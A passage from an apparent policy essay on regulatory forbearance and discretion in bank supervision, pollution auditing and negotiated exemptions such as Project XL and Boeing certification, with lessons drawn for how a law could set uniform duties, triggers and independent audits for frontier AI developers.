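After the first losses, Harrow may not pay a dividend of $6 million, because that would take its ratio just below 4 percent. At 3.6 percent, it must give its regulator a plan for rebuilding its capital. At 2.6 percent, the regulator should order it to sell shares or find a buyer. If Harrow reports a ratio of 1.6 percent on 1 March, the regulator has until 30 May to close it or get the FDIC's consent to wait. The stricter certification does not apply until 26 November.

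Harrow still has $15 million of equity when the countdown starts. If its accounts are accurate and regulators sell its assets without further loss, the insurance fund pays nothing. The law aimed for this outcome in the great majority of failures.

### The first real test

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so regulators rarely had reason to use the rule before the financial crisis. GAO followed 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. A further 46 disappeared, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 were open, no longer undercapitalised and off the problem list.

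All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. For 25 other banks that failed without entering the process, the median was 29.1 percent. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower among banks that had entered the process, but the difference was not statistically significant.

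This comparison cannot show what the statute achieved, because both groups operated under it and the second group was small and contained larger banks. A comparison over time is slightly more favourable to the statute. Edwards cites studies that put losses at 18 to 26 percent of failed banks' assets before the statute and at around 17 percent in the calmer years after it, but losses in the crisis were higher than in either period.

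There is better evidence that the rule sped up closure, the last step. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters, whereas many thrifts had stayed open for years while insolvent. Regulators closed 157 banks in 2010, even though the insurance fund's balance had been negative since the previous year. The FDIC did have an advantage over the thrift regulators, because it could collect premiums from banks in advance. Banks also deteriorated unusually fast in 2008, which would have shortened the time to closure under any rule.

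Officials told GAO that the process helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to forbear. It gave them a set procedure to follow, which mattered because few had closed a bank since the 1980s. FDIC officials added that the 90-day period gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank and led to higher bids. These are regulators' opinions of a system they administered, but the claim about resisting pressure is quite plausible, because an official can answer a politician's request for more time by pointing to a statutory deadline.

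### Leniency before the trigger

A bank's loans have usually been going bad for a while by the time its capital falls below a threshold, and supervisors have often known it. GAO looked at 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010 and found that 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in their last two years. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

Many of these warnings led to little action. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 percent had received no enforcement action until their last 90 days, apart from actions under the capital rule. For half of the 60, the first such enforcement action came in the last 180 days. Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on, and the 28 percent figure fell to about 8 percent for later failures. Regulators could have demanded extra capital from an individual bank at any time, but GAO found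 that they often did so late or not at all.

A fixed trigger is thus a last resort, and it does not make officials use their other powers promptly. In its history of the 1980s, the FDIC claimed that it had acted earlier and more severely against failing banks in that decade than the new rule would have required. If so, officials who normally waited for banks to reach the thresholds before intervening would have become more lenient.

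The more serious weakness is that the trigger depends on reported capital, which depends on how the bank and its supervisors value its loans. In Harrow's second stage, its accounts show equity of $45 million, or 4.6 percent of assets, which makes it adequately capitalised. Suppose that borrowers have stopped paying on $60 million of loans that Harrow still values in full but that are worth only half that amount. Writing them down by $30 million would leave equity of $15 million on assets of $955 million, or 1.6 percent, and Harrow would be critically undercapitalised.

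Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the cost of this kind of delay for 433 US commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. They kept the existing 2 percent threshold but applied standard write-downs to nonperforming assets, which are mostly loans on which borrowers have fallen behind (Hellegaard 2017, *Closing Failing Banks Sooner Could Save Billions of Dollars*). By that measure, the banks crossed the threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them. They calculated that closing the banks at that point could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost the FDIC.

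That figure is an upper estimate and covers only banks that eventually closed. A stricter measure would also have caught some banks that went on to recover, and closing those would have been a loss. According to GAO, the sooner any early trigger operates, the more healthy banks it hits by mistake. Still, the estimate suggests that much of the expensive delay happened before the statutory deadline began to run.

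The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG 2011) reviewed the crisis and found that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. It attributed the rule's limited effect to its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn. This is compatible with Cole and White's result, because officials can follow the rule correctly once a bank reports too little capital and still have let it overstate its capital for a year beforehand.

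Of the four steps, fixed triggers reduced leniency mainly at the sanction step, where officials could previously leave an insolvent institution open indefinitely. Leniency persisted in the months before any threshold applied and at the finding step, where officials could still accept optimistic valuations. Triggers did less to constrain the standard. Edwards notes that regulators set most of the capital levels themselves and control the accounting rules behind them.

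Standard write-downs would leave less room for lenient findings, because the same formula would apply to every bank's bad loans. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, points out that depositors could also use a capital ratio based on these write-downs to monitor their own bank. Outsiders would then be more likely to notice when a regulator was waiting too long.

An AI law could copy banking's fixed triggers by requiring a regulator to halt a release whenever a model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. But if the developer runs the test, it can get a lower score by questioning the model less skilfully, much as a bank can report more capital by valuing bad loans generously. Banks have long-established accounting standards, and an overvalued loan eventually produces a visible loss, whereas a poor safety test may never come to light unless someone misuses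 the model. Leniency in deciding whether a trigger has been met would therefore probably be a bigger problem for AI than it was for banking.

The veto over exceptions is easier to transfer to AI regulation. A statute could let an AI regulator excuse a developer from a deadline only if a second agency agreed and both published their reasons. Officials could still deal with unusual cases, but a regulator that had grown too close to a developer could not grant an exception alone.

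### When many banks are weak

A trigger that works for one failing bank may be hard to apply when dozens reach it together. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested whether governments hesitate in that situation. They followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging market countries from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks in the sample, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32.

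Brown and Dinç used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a bank will fail at a given moment if it has survived until then. They counted a bank as failed when the government took it over or revoked its licence. Banks could also leave the sample by being acquired, since a weak bank may find a buyer before the government acts. The model included each bank's capital, income and size, and whether an election was near. Further tests added the state of the economy and any banking crisis.

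They found that governments were slower to act against a bank of a given strength when the country's other banks were weak. The rate at which banks lost their independence to the government was about 15 to 40 percent higher in a country whose other banks were at the 75th percentile of health than in one where they were at the 25th.

Public finances seem to explain part of the effect, which was smaller where the government had a budget surplus or only a small deficit. It was larger for big banks and for weak ones. Brown and Dinç found no sign that governments delayed closing a failing bank because other banks had lent to it, though their annual data could easily miss overnight loans.

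The study covers only takeovers and closures, so it would miss cases where a government restricted a bank's activities or lent it money instead. It also doesn't compare countries with and without fixed triggers, and some of the delays may have been sensible. But it supports the worry that a shared deadline becomes less credible when several frontier AI developers miss it together.

### Leaving the triggers to the regulator

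After the 2008 crisis, Congress extended early intervention to the largest financial companies, but with much less specific rules than it had set for prompt corrective action. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to design a system of "early remediation" for these companies. Edwards notes that Congress wrote more than ten pages on prompt corrective action but only half a page on early remediation. The act set no numerical thresholds and did not require a company to be put into receivership at any level of distress.

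Disagreement between agencies also has opposite effects under the two laws. An ordinary bank's main regulator needs the FDIC's consent to delay closure beyond 90 days. Under the Dodd-Frank procedure for liquidating a large financial company, two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary must all agree before the company enters receivership, so requiring more agencies to agree makes forbearance more likely.

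Before the Federal Reserve had proposed any rules, Edwards predicted that it would avoid limiting its own discretion. A recent precedent was the Securities and Exchange Commission's voluntary programme for investment banks, whose members were supposed to hold reserves that they could turn into cash, usually within 24 hours. Lehman Brothers used a five-day standard instead, and the commission never made it comply. Lehman also failed two tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis, and the commission required no action. The same written standard applied to every member, but nothing required officials to act when a member missed it.

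Large firms may get gentler treatment even under precise rules. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. Every leading AI developer would count as a large firm, so officials would probably enforce a trigger against one less strictly than the treatment of small banks after 2008 suggests.

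### Silicon Valley Bank and the new limits on supervisors

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without passing through the capital categories. It had invested heavily in bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose, and its depositors then rushed to withdraw their money. An essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, likens the bank to the thrifts and describes it as a bond fund attached to a smaller loan business. Regulatory accounting allowed the bank to record the bonds at values that made its reported capital look healthy, so the fixed triggers were not set off.

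The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank described both lighter rules for banks of that size and slow action on faults that supervisors already knew about. The lighter rules were lawful tailoring, but the slow action was forbearance. It concerned faults in how the bank managed its risks, which had no equivalent of the 90-day limit for closing critically undercapitalized banks.

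The US agencies have since moved to restrict supervisors' discretion, mainly to stop them from being too strict. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" in terms of material financial harm, and to limit when examiners may formally demand that a bank fix a problem. The following month the Federal Reserve told its examiners, in a published set of principles, to focus on material financial risks rather than on procedures and paperwork.

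Critics of bank supervision disagree about what is wrong with it. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, February 2026), a presentation that draws on Verner's research with Correia and Luck on strict examiners, lists the main complaints. Some critics say that supervisors miss risks or act too late, which makes crises more expensive. Others, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, say that supervisors restrict credit too much. Supporters of narrower powers also say that supervision is unfair because a bank cannot easily challenge a demand that rests on an examiner's judgement. On the other side, the legal scholar Jeremy Kress described a push for more rule-bound supervision during the first Trump administration as part of a "war on supervision".

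Prompt corrective action and the 2025 proposal both replace judgement with rules, but have opposite effects on leniency. The 1991 rule obliges officials to act once a bank falls below a threshold. The proposal would prevent them from making some demands until they can show that a fault threatens material harm, and even then would not require them to act. Its supporters can reply that examiners who spend less time on paperwork will notice serious dangers sooner. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, supervisors had already noticed serious faults but were slow to insist on repairs, and a higher burden of proof would not have made them act faster.

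## Natural and field experiments on inspectors' discretion

At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors noticed serious faults and acted slowly. One failure can't show whether other supervisors would have acted sooner under the same rules. Comparing lenient regulators with strict ones doesn't help much either, because firms can often choose who regulates them. If the firms under a lenient regulator do badly, the leniency may be to blame, or risky firms may have chosen that regulator for its leniency. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, give the example of Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after a previous regulator had begun to look harder at its property appraisals.

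Researchers can separate these explanations when a timetable or a lottery decides which inspector a firm gets. Such studies hold the written rules constant and vary the inspector or the inspector's discretion. None of them compares uniform duties with firm-specific terms, but they can show how much leniency remains when the rules are uniform and how valuable an inspector's discretion is.

### One bank, two examiners

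A state banking department and a federal regulator both supervise each US bank with a state charter. The federal regulator is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC otherwise. Both supervisors used to examine the bank in the same year. Congress wanted to spare banks the duplicate exams, and after it passed the Riegle Act in 1994, state and federal examiners began to take turns at most of these banks, every 12 months or, at smaller banks, every 18. They alternate on a set schedule regardless of the bank's condition.

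Every bank examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The name stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the bank's insurance premium and stop it from opening branches or merging. State and federal examiners use the same scale and criteria, so a bank whose condition hasn't changed should get the same rating from both.

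Federal and state examiners often rated the same bank differently. Agarwal and colleagues studied examinations from 1996 to 2010, comparing each bank's ratings only with its own ratings at other dates. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal downgrades as almost twice as frequent, though the ratio is nearer 1.6. The Federal Reserve differed more from the states (73 percent of downgrades against 27) than the FDIC did (60 against 40). State examiners also made 55 percent of the upgrades, so the average rating worsened after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones.

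Federal examiners were harsher on all six parts of the rating. The gap was largest for management, which examiners must judge with few calculations to guide them. We would expect this if uniform wording constrains officials mainly where it is also precise. But the gap remained even for capital, where the wording is more precise.

Banks also behaved differently while a federal agency was in charge, reporting more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks adjusted their books in anticipation of stricter examinations. If so, the measured gap in ratings is smaller than it would have been if the visits had been a surprise.

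The rotation covers only banks rated 1 or 2, most of them small. A bank in serious trouble leaves the schedule, so the study measures how officials treat fairly healthy firms and provides little direct evidence on the hardest cases.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that alternation was a sensible division of labour, in which the state did a quick check and the federal agency a thorough one. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades, which they would have had no reason to do if they were just doing a lighter check. They also became more lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was weak and thorough examinations mattered most.

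Supervision was significantly more lenient after the rotation began than when the stricter agency examined the bank every time. Adding a second regulator therefore does not necessarily reduce leniency. An agency can block an exception that requires its consent, but if it only takes turns with another agency, the other undoes its work at the next visit.

The explanation for the states' leniency changed between drafts. In the January 2012 version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) named industry capture as a partial cause. Banks pay examination fees to their state but not to the federal agencies, and larger banks pay higher fees. The gap between state and federal ratings was also wider for larger banks, as would be expected if states feared losing the banks that paid them most. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues described their evidence on causes as far from conclusive.

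By April 2013, Agarwal and colleagues had dropped capture from the summary and attributed the leniency to concern for the local economy, with local unemployment as the strongest predictor, and to state agencies' shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" through which officials move to jobs in the industry. According to the earlier draft, state examiners did not systematically overturn federal downgrades, but according to the later one they partly offset them, so the claim about reversals deserves less confidence than the basic gap in leniency between state and federal examiners.

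The later explanation is less damning than capture. An official who spares a bank to protect local jobs may be acting on a reasonable view of the public interest. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the leniency would count as capture only if the industry had intended it and brought it about. But the bank still gets easier treatment than it would have under the same rules a year earlier, so uniform rules have to withstand both well-meant and self-interested leniency. An AI regulator in a state or country that relies on developers for jobs and tax revenue would have the same motive to be lenient.

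Between the two drafts, in March 2012, the state supervisors' professional association published a letter of objection (CSBS 2012). It complained that the economists had not consulted any state regulator and called the claim of capture unsubstantiated and insulting. It also pointed out that the paper's opening example, the failure of Washington Mutual, involved no state supervisor. The economists thanked the association for its comments in the 2013 draft but kept the example.

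The letter's main technical objection was that state and federal examiners are less independent than the study assumed, because they share findings throughout and, in a joint examination, settle the rating together whichever agency leads. This is probably true, but it would tend to hide a difference between the agencies rather than create one, since an agreed rating does not show how far apart they were. Agarwal and colleagues also report that their results held when they excluded the larger banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which have joint examinations.

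CSBS had a stronger argument when it denied that the harsher rating must be the correct one. Examiners have to weigh a bank's management and local conditions as well as its figures, and the letter argued that it would have been wrong during the crisis to treat regions alike when their economic circumstances were very different. If two examiners' ratings differ, at least one examiner is departing from a common standard, but the difference doesn't show which.

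Agarwal and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at later outcomes. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay their government aid from the 2008 crisis. Failed banks' assets also sold at bigger discounts in those states. Within the sample, banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to fail afterwards. But a local slump could both make examiners more lenient and cause banks to fail, and the paper's finding about unemployment makes that a serious possibility.

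### Strict examiners in the 2008 crisis

Correia, Luck and Verner used the same rotation to get better evidence on consequences. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, at the start of the worst phase of the crisis. Banks on the rotation whose last examination had been by a state regulator were then due for a federal examination, and the others were due for a state one. Nobody had planned the schedule with a crisis in mind. At the end of 2007 the two groups were nearly identical in ratings, size, capital, profits and bad loans, and Verner's conference slides report no statistically significant difference on any of nine measures.

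The study counts a bank as strictly supervised if a federal agency led at least one of its examinations in the 18 months after Lehman's failure. Because supervisors seek out banks they already worry about, the study uses the pre-crisis examination schedule to isolate the part of this strictness that was due to scheduling. One examination could affect a bank for years, because a downgrade took the bank off the rotation and overstretched supervisors then concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled.

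The table gives estimates from the October 2025 version. Except in the two rows on failed banks, the averages cover all eligible banks with available data, about 3,600 for most outcomes and 3,100 for lending.

| Outcome, mid-2008 to end of 2013 | Average | Effect of early strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| Any public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
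| Prompt corrective action | 1.8% | +1.1 points |
| Failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Days from Lehman's failure to closure (failed banks) | 962 | −432 |
| Insurer's loss as a share of assets (failed banks) | 22% | −9.2 points |
| Growth in total loans | 14% | −5.8 points |

The effect on failure is about as large as the average failure rate. Strict supervisors cause banks to fail because failure here nearly always means that officials decided to close the bank. Of 557 commercial bank failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks. Some banks thus stayed open in the crisis only because they were scheduled for a state examiner, although the written rules were the same.

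This also explains an apparent conflict with the earlier study, which linked lenient states to more bank failures. Leniency over many years may allow more banks to become weak, while strictness during a crisis closes banks that are already weak.

The estimate for failure is fairly precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.5 points. The estimates for speed and cost are less precise because they rest on only 116 failed banks. The interval for how much earlier banks closed runs from about two months to more than two years, and the interval for the reduction in the insurer's loss runs from zero to about 19 points.

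The saving is also measured per failed bank, so the insurer's total cost could still rise. If 20 of 1,000 banks with assets of $100 million each failed under lenient examiners, and each failure cost the insurer 27 percent of the bank's assets, the total would be $540 million. By the study's estimates, strict examiners would close 52 of those banks at about 18 percent each, or $936 million. Strictness would save the insurer money overall only if enough of the 32 additional banks would have failed later at a higher cost. Verner and his co-authors accept that strict examiners probably close healthier banks at the margin, which lowers the average loss without saving anything on a given bank. They calculate that faster closure accounts for at most about a third of the reduction.

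The fall in lending is also ambiguous. Some of the missing loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, and losing those is a benefit. But business lending, where defaults were less common, fell too, and strictly supervised banks cut about 3 percent of their branches. By 2018 the difference in total lending had disappeared. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect on loan growth over a longer, mostly calm period, so the harm to borrowers may be largely confined to crises. Verner's paper also cites Granja and Leuz, who found that lending increased after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed and thrifts came under stricter supervisors.

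The row on prompt corrective action matters because that rule has fixed numerical triggers. The same bank was more likely to set them off if a strict examiner had checked its books and made it recognise losses. Among failing banks, the ratio of equity to assets fell by about 9 percentage points in their last five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only when the banks revised accounts they had already submitted. Some of these revisions would have come eventually without an examiner. Even so, a uniform and precise threshold did not guarantee uniform treatment, because the figure a bank reported depended partly on its examiner.

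In the summary of the July 2026 revision, Verner and his co-authors now write that closures are based on hard information about capital, and that supervision itself partly produces that information. The direction of the main results is unchanged, but in the summary they now make the slightly weaker claim that strictness "can contract credit".

Tomy (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, thinks it shows the effects of stricter supervision rather than the value of supervision in general, and that it cannot be used to determine how strict supervisors should be. Supervisors also do much behind the scenes that ratings do not capture, and that work may explain some of the effects. Her most relevant concern is that what happens to a bank, and to the supply of credit around it, can depend on which examiner it happens to get.

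Individual examiners, as well as agencies, may affect a bank's ratings. Tomy also reviewed *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, in which Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach attribute 20 to 30 percent of the variation in ratings to the examiner rather than to the bank's public accounts. She warns that this share includes random noise and anything their statistical model left out. It also includes private information that examiners uncovered, so the share overstates the effect of personal leniency or severity.

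### Choosing whom to inspect

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that officials should have some freedom in choosing which plants to inspect, although the bank studies might suggest giving officials as little freedom as possible. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator, which enforces emission standards at industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants. The regulator still chose where its ordinary inspections went, but it had to assign the extra ones at random.

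Doubling the number of inspections raised plants' compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that this was because the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. They used the experiment to estimate a model in which the regulator knows roughly how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimated that half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten, and that an inspection assigned by the regulator cuts pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

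Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information. Even poor information can make inspections much more effective, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are very dirty, and an inspection cuts pollution by 12 units at each of those plants but by only 1 unit at any other. A random inspection then cuts pollution by 2.1 units on average. If the regulator draws up a list of suspected very dirty plants and is wrong about half of them, inspecting a plant on the list achieves an average cut of 6.5 units, about three times as much. With perfect information, the average would be 12.

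The threefold figure comes from simulations with a model that assumes the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as possible, so it does not show what happens when officials use their discretion to keep inspectors away from friends. The finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, and it is good evidence that this regulator mostly sent its inspectors to the right places. A law requiring equal or random inspections for the sake of fairness would have wasted many of those inspections.

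Inspectors' judgement is less useful where other information is good. Verner's slides compare CAMELS ratings with predictions based on banks' published accounts. Each is scored by the chance that it ranks a bank that later fails as riskier than one that survives, so guessing at random scores 0.5. For failures within a year, ratings score 0.960 and the accounts 0.936 when tested on new data. For failures four to five years away, ratings score 0.656 and the accounts 0.778. Tomy considers predicting failure a year ahead a low bar, since simple accounting ratios have long been able to do so.

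AI developers publish nothing comparable to a bank's quarterly accounts, so the AI case is closer to Gujarat than to American banking. An inspector who knows which team is behind schedule, or which tests a developer struggled with last year, has information that no formula contains. A new AI regulator would not have that knowledge at first, so letting it choose what to inspect would help only as it gained experience.

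### Auditors that the plant chooses

Regulators often rely on private auditors instead of sending their own staff. Gujarat required many of its more polluting plants to submit regular environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator. All these plants had to submit audits, and a common set of limits applied, so the duty was uniform rather than firm-specific.

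Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different auditing arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system. At these plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

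Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the share was 59 percent according to independent measurements. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

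The contrast between 7 and 59 percent is the clearest example in these studies of a uniform duty failing when someone has to establish the facts. Nobody granted a waiver or relaxed the limit. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. It left the limits unchanged and didn't tell auditors how strict to be.

The experiment introduced these changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only part of the system. Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities. If only three can do it, and a developer is a major customer of all three, choosing one at random would not make the auditor independent of the developer. Central payment would still help, because the auditor would no longer depend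 on the developer for the audit fee.

Repeating an auditor's measurements would be harder for AI than for smokestacks, where a second technician can measure the same gas with the same instrument. If a second team tests a model and finds a dangerous ability that the auditor missed, the auditor may have been dishonest, or the second team may have been better at questioning the model. A regulator could reduce this ambiguity by requiring auditors to keep full records of their tests so that others can rerun them. An AI law that requires an independent audit without settling who selects, pays and checks the auditor risks producing audits like Gujarat's old ones.

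### Where to look and what to excuse

These studies involve two kinds of discretion that people often treat as one. Discretion in targeting is the freedom to decide where to look, including which firms to visit, when, and which records to open. Discretion in excusing is the freedom to decide whether to excuse a shortfall once there is evidence of it. The regulator in Gujarat was targeting when it inspected one plant ten times and another not at all. A state examiner who saw enough bad loans to justify a rating of 3 but gave the bank a 2 was excusing.

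The case for uniform duties is compatible with letting inspectors decide whom to inspect and how often. A statute can give every developer the same ninety-day testing duty, with no waivers, and still let inspectors go wherever they expect to find trouble. Suppose an official hears that Larkfield has lost half of its safety team and decides to inspect it twice this year instead of once. She is using what she knows to direct scarce effort, and the statute can allow that. If she then discovers that Larkfield ran thirty days of tests and she records ninety, she is excusing a violation, which the statute can forbid.

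Targeting can also conceal favouritism, because an official who wants to protect Larkfield can avoid finding a breach she would have to excuse by never visiting it. One remedy is to guarantee every firm a minimum number of inspections and let officials choose where to send the rest. Another is to assign a few inspections at random. In Gujarat such visits did little to reduce pollution, but researchers used them to assess how well the regulator had chosen its own targets. A legislature could use a small number of random inspections to find out whether inspectors have been avoiding any firm.

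A third possible safeguard is to rotate inspectors on a fixed schedule, as bank regulators do with examiners. Rotation stops a firm from keeping a friendly examiner for years, and it leaves the examiner's judgement intact. In banking, it did not make state examiners stricter, but it brought in an examiner with different incentives every second visit, and anyone with access to the ratings could see the difference between them.

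Discretion to penalise some facilities more leniently than others may reduce violations overall. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) studied how California's regulators penalise facilities that break water-quality rules. Similar violations drew different penalties, which could reflect officials' preferences or their knowledge of how hard each facility finds it to comply. To separate the two, Kang and Silveira fitted a model to the enforcement records. They then simulated a policy that removed officials' freedom to vary penalties between facilities, and estimated that violations would become more frequent.

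Suppose facility A will comply if it expects a penalty above 4, and facility B only if it expects one above 14. A uniform penalty of 10 makes only A comply. An official who knows both facilities can threaten A with 5 and B with 15. The average threat is still 10, but now both comply. A uniform penalty of 15 would also make both comply, but it would be needlessly severe whenever A broke a rule by accident, and large penalties take more effort to defend in court.

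In this example the official uses discretion to be harsher on the firm that is harder to deter. If she instead sympathised with B because compliance was expensive for it, and threatened it with a penalty of only 5, B would stay in violation, as it does under the uniform penalty of 10. Her knowledge of the two facilities would then have achieved nothing. Kang and Silveira's estimate concerns the officials California actually had, and it comes from a model rather than a trial of the uniform policy. A legislature cannot infer from it what to expect from an agency that is new or close to its industry.

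A law can keep some of the benefit of varied penalties without letting an official choose the amount. It could set fines as a percentage of revenue, so that a rate high enough to deter a small developer would not produce a trivial fine for a large one. This formula would not account for how much a particular developer gains by releasing a model early, which a well-informed official might be able to estimate.

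Because there are only about five leading developers, a regulator can inspect all of them and doesn't have to choose among firms. It still has to choose which model to examine, which test results to rerun and which employees to interview. A developer that knew those choices in advance could prepare for them, as the banks seem to have done before federal visits. A statute that gave every developer the same published inspection checklist would make that preparation easy.

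## Negotiated and firm-specific terms in other industries

Inspectors can treat two firms differently under the same rule, and governments sometimes go further and give one firm its own rule. US authorities gave an Intel factory relief from pollution permits, excused two Boeing airliners from a cockpit standard and stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing. European supervisors set an extra capital requirement for each large bank. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they show what governments can do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

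### Project XL: relief in return for better results

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began Project XL, short for "eXcellence and Leadership". It let individual sites depart from general environmental rules if they promised better results. EPA expected each project to save money, involve the local community, and produce better results than compliance with current and future regulations would.

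Intel sponsored one of the first eight projects, at a new chip factory in Chandler, Arizona. A chip may sell for only a short time before a newer one replaces it, so waiting for a permit review could be very costly, as EPA acknowledged. The agreement replaced separate limits on different sources of air pollution with a cap on emissions from the whole site.

Suppose a factory has three production lines that emit 8, 9 and 8 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and each has a limit of 10. A new process would raise the first line to 13 tonnes and lower the second to 3. Total emissions would fall from 25 tonnes to 24, but the first line would exceed its limit, so the company would need a new permit before starting. If the limit were instead a single cap of 25 tonnes for the whole site, the company could start immediately.

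Intel made other promises in return, several of which had little to do with air pollution. According to EPA, they included setting buildings back from the property line twenty times farther than local zoning required, reducing employees' driving, and donating equipment. It is hard to judge whether such a bundle is a good bargain, because there is no common unit for comparing building setbacks with solvent emissions.

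Even the cap is hard to judge without knowing what the factory would have emitted anyway. If the old limits allowed 100 tonnes but the factory emitted only 40, a cap of 60 would be 40 percent below the old limits but would still let pollution rise by half. An AI regulator would have both problems if Larkfield offered to pay for outside safety research in return for a shorter test.

Outsiders could see more of this agreement than they usually see of bank supervision. The team that negotiated it included EPA, the state, the county, the city, the Gila River Indian Community and four members of the public. Intel combined its routine reports to regulators into one. EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (2001) also records an annual meeting with the stakeholders in 1998 and a mid-course review in January 1999.

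Public participation had limits, though. Everyone on the team apart from EPA and Intel represented the state or the area around the factory, so people who lived near other chip factories were not represented. Yet EPA chose pilots for their potential to be used elsewhere, and in EPA's *Final Project Agreement* (1996) Intel said it expected to help apply the same approach at other plants around Chandler. The four residents on the team were also unlikely to know as much as Intel's engineers about what the factory could achieve.

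Negotiation was slow and expensive. EPA had planned for a project to go from proposal to signature in six months, but Intel's took almost seventeen, from June 1995 to November 1996. By August 1998 only nine projects were under way, against a goal of fifty. Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek, of the research institute Resources for the Future, surveyed participants and estimated that developing an agreement cost each firm more than $450,000 on average. Most of that cost came from dealing with EPA rather than meeting with the public, and complex proposals cost more than simple ones. These costs favoured large companies and discouraged the inventive proposals the programme was meant to attract.

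Frontier AI developers could easily afford such a sum. The delay would matter more, because a developer can release several models in seventeen months, and an agreement about the first model might be obsolete before the parties signed it.

The programme's legal basis was also doubtful. Congress never gave EPA a general power to waive environmental statutes for Project XL sites, so the agency could use the flexibility in its regulations and permits but could not release Intel from the Clean Air Act. Private citizens can sue polluters under that act, so a company that relied on EPA's assurance alone risked a lawsuit for doing what its agreement permitted. Intel had more protection because state and county officials revised its air permit alongside the agreement, according to a letter from EPA (1996).

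The agreement expired at the end of 2001. By then, a similar group of local, state and federal representatives had negotiated a renewal, which EPA's administrator signed in January 2002. The renewal suggests that the participants were satisfied, but it does not show that the air was cleaner than it would have been under ordinary permits.

### Boeing: relief from the legislature

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and it can amend an old certificate to cover a new variant. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the FAA can then waive current requirements if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety. According to The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged*, the FAA repeatedly let new variants of the Boeing 737, which dates from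 the 1960s, fall short of current cockpit standards because the aircraft had proved largely safe in service.

After two 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress took away some of this discretion in December 2020. It barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner after a two-year deadline unless the aircraft's alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide which fault to deal with first. The duty was uniform, and the FAA could not excuse Boeing from it.

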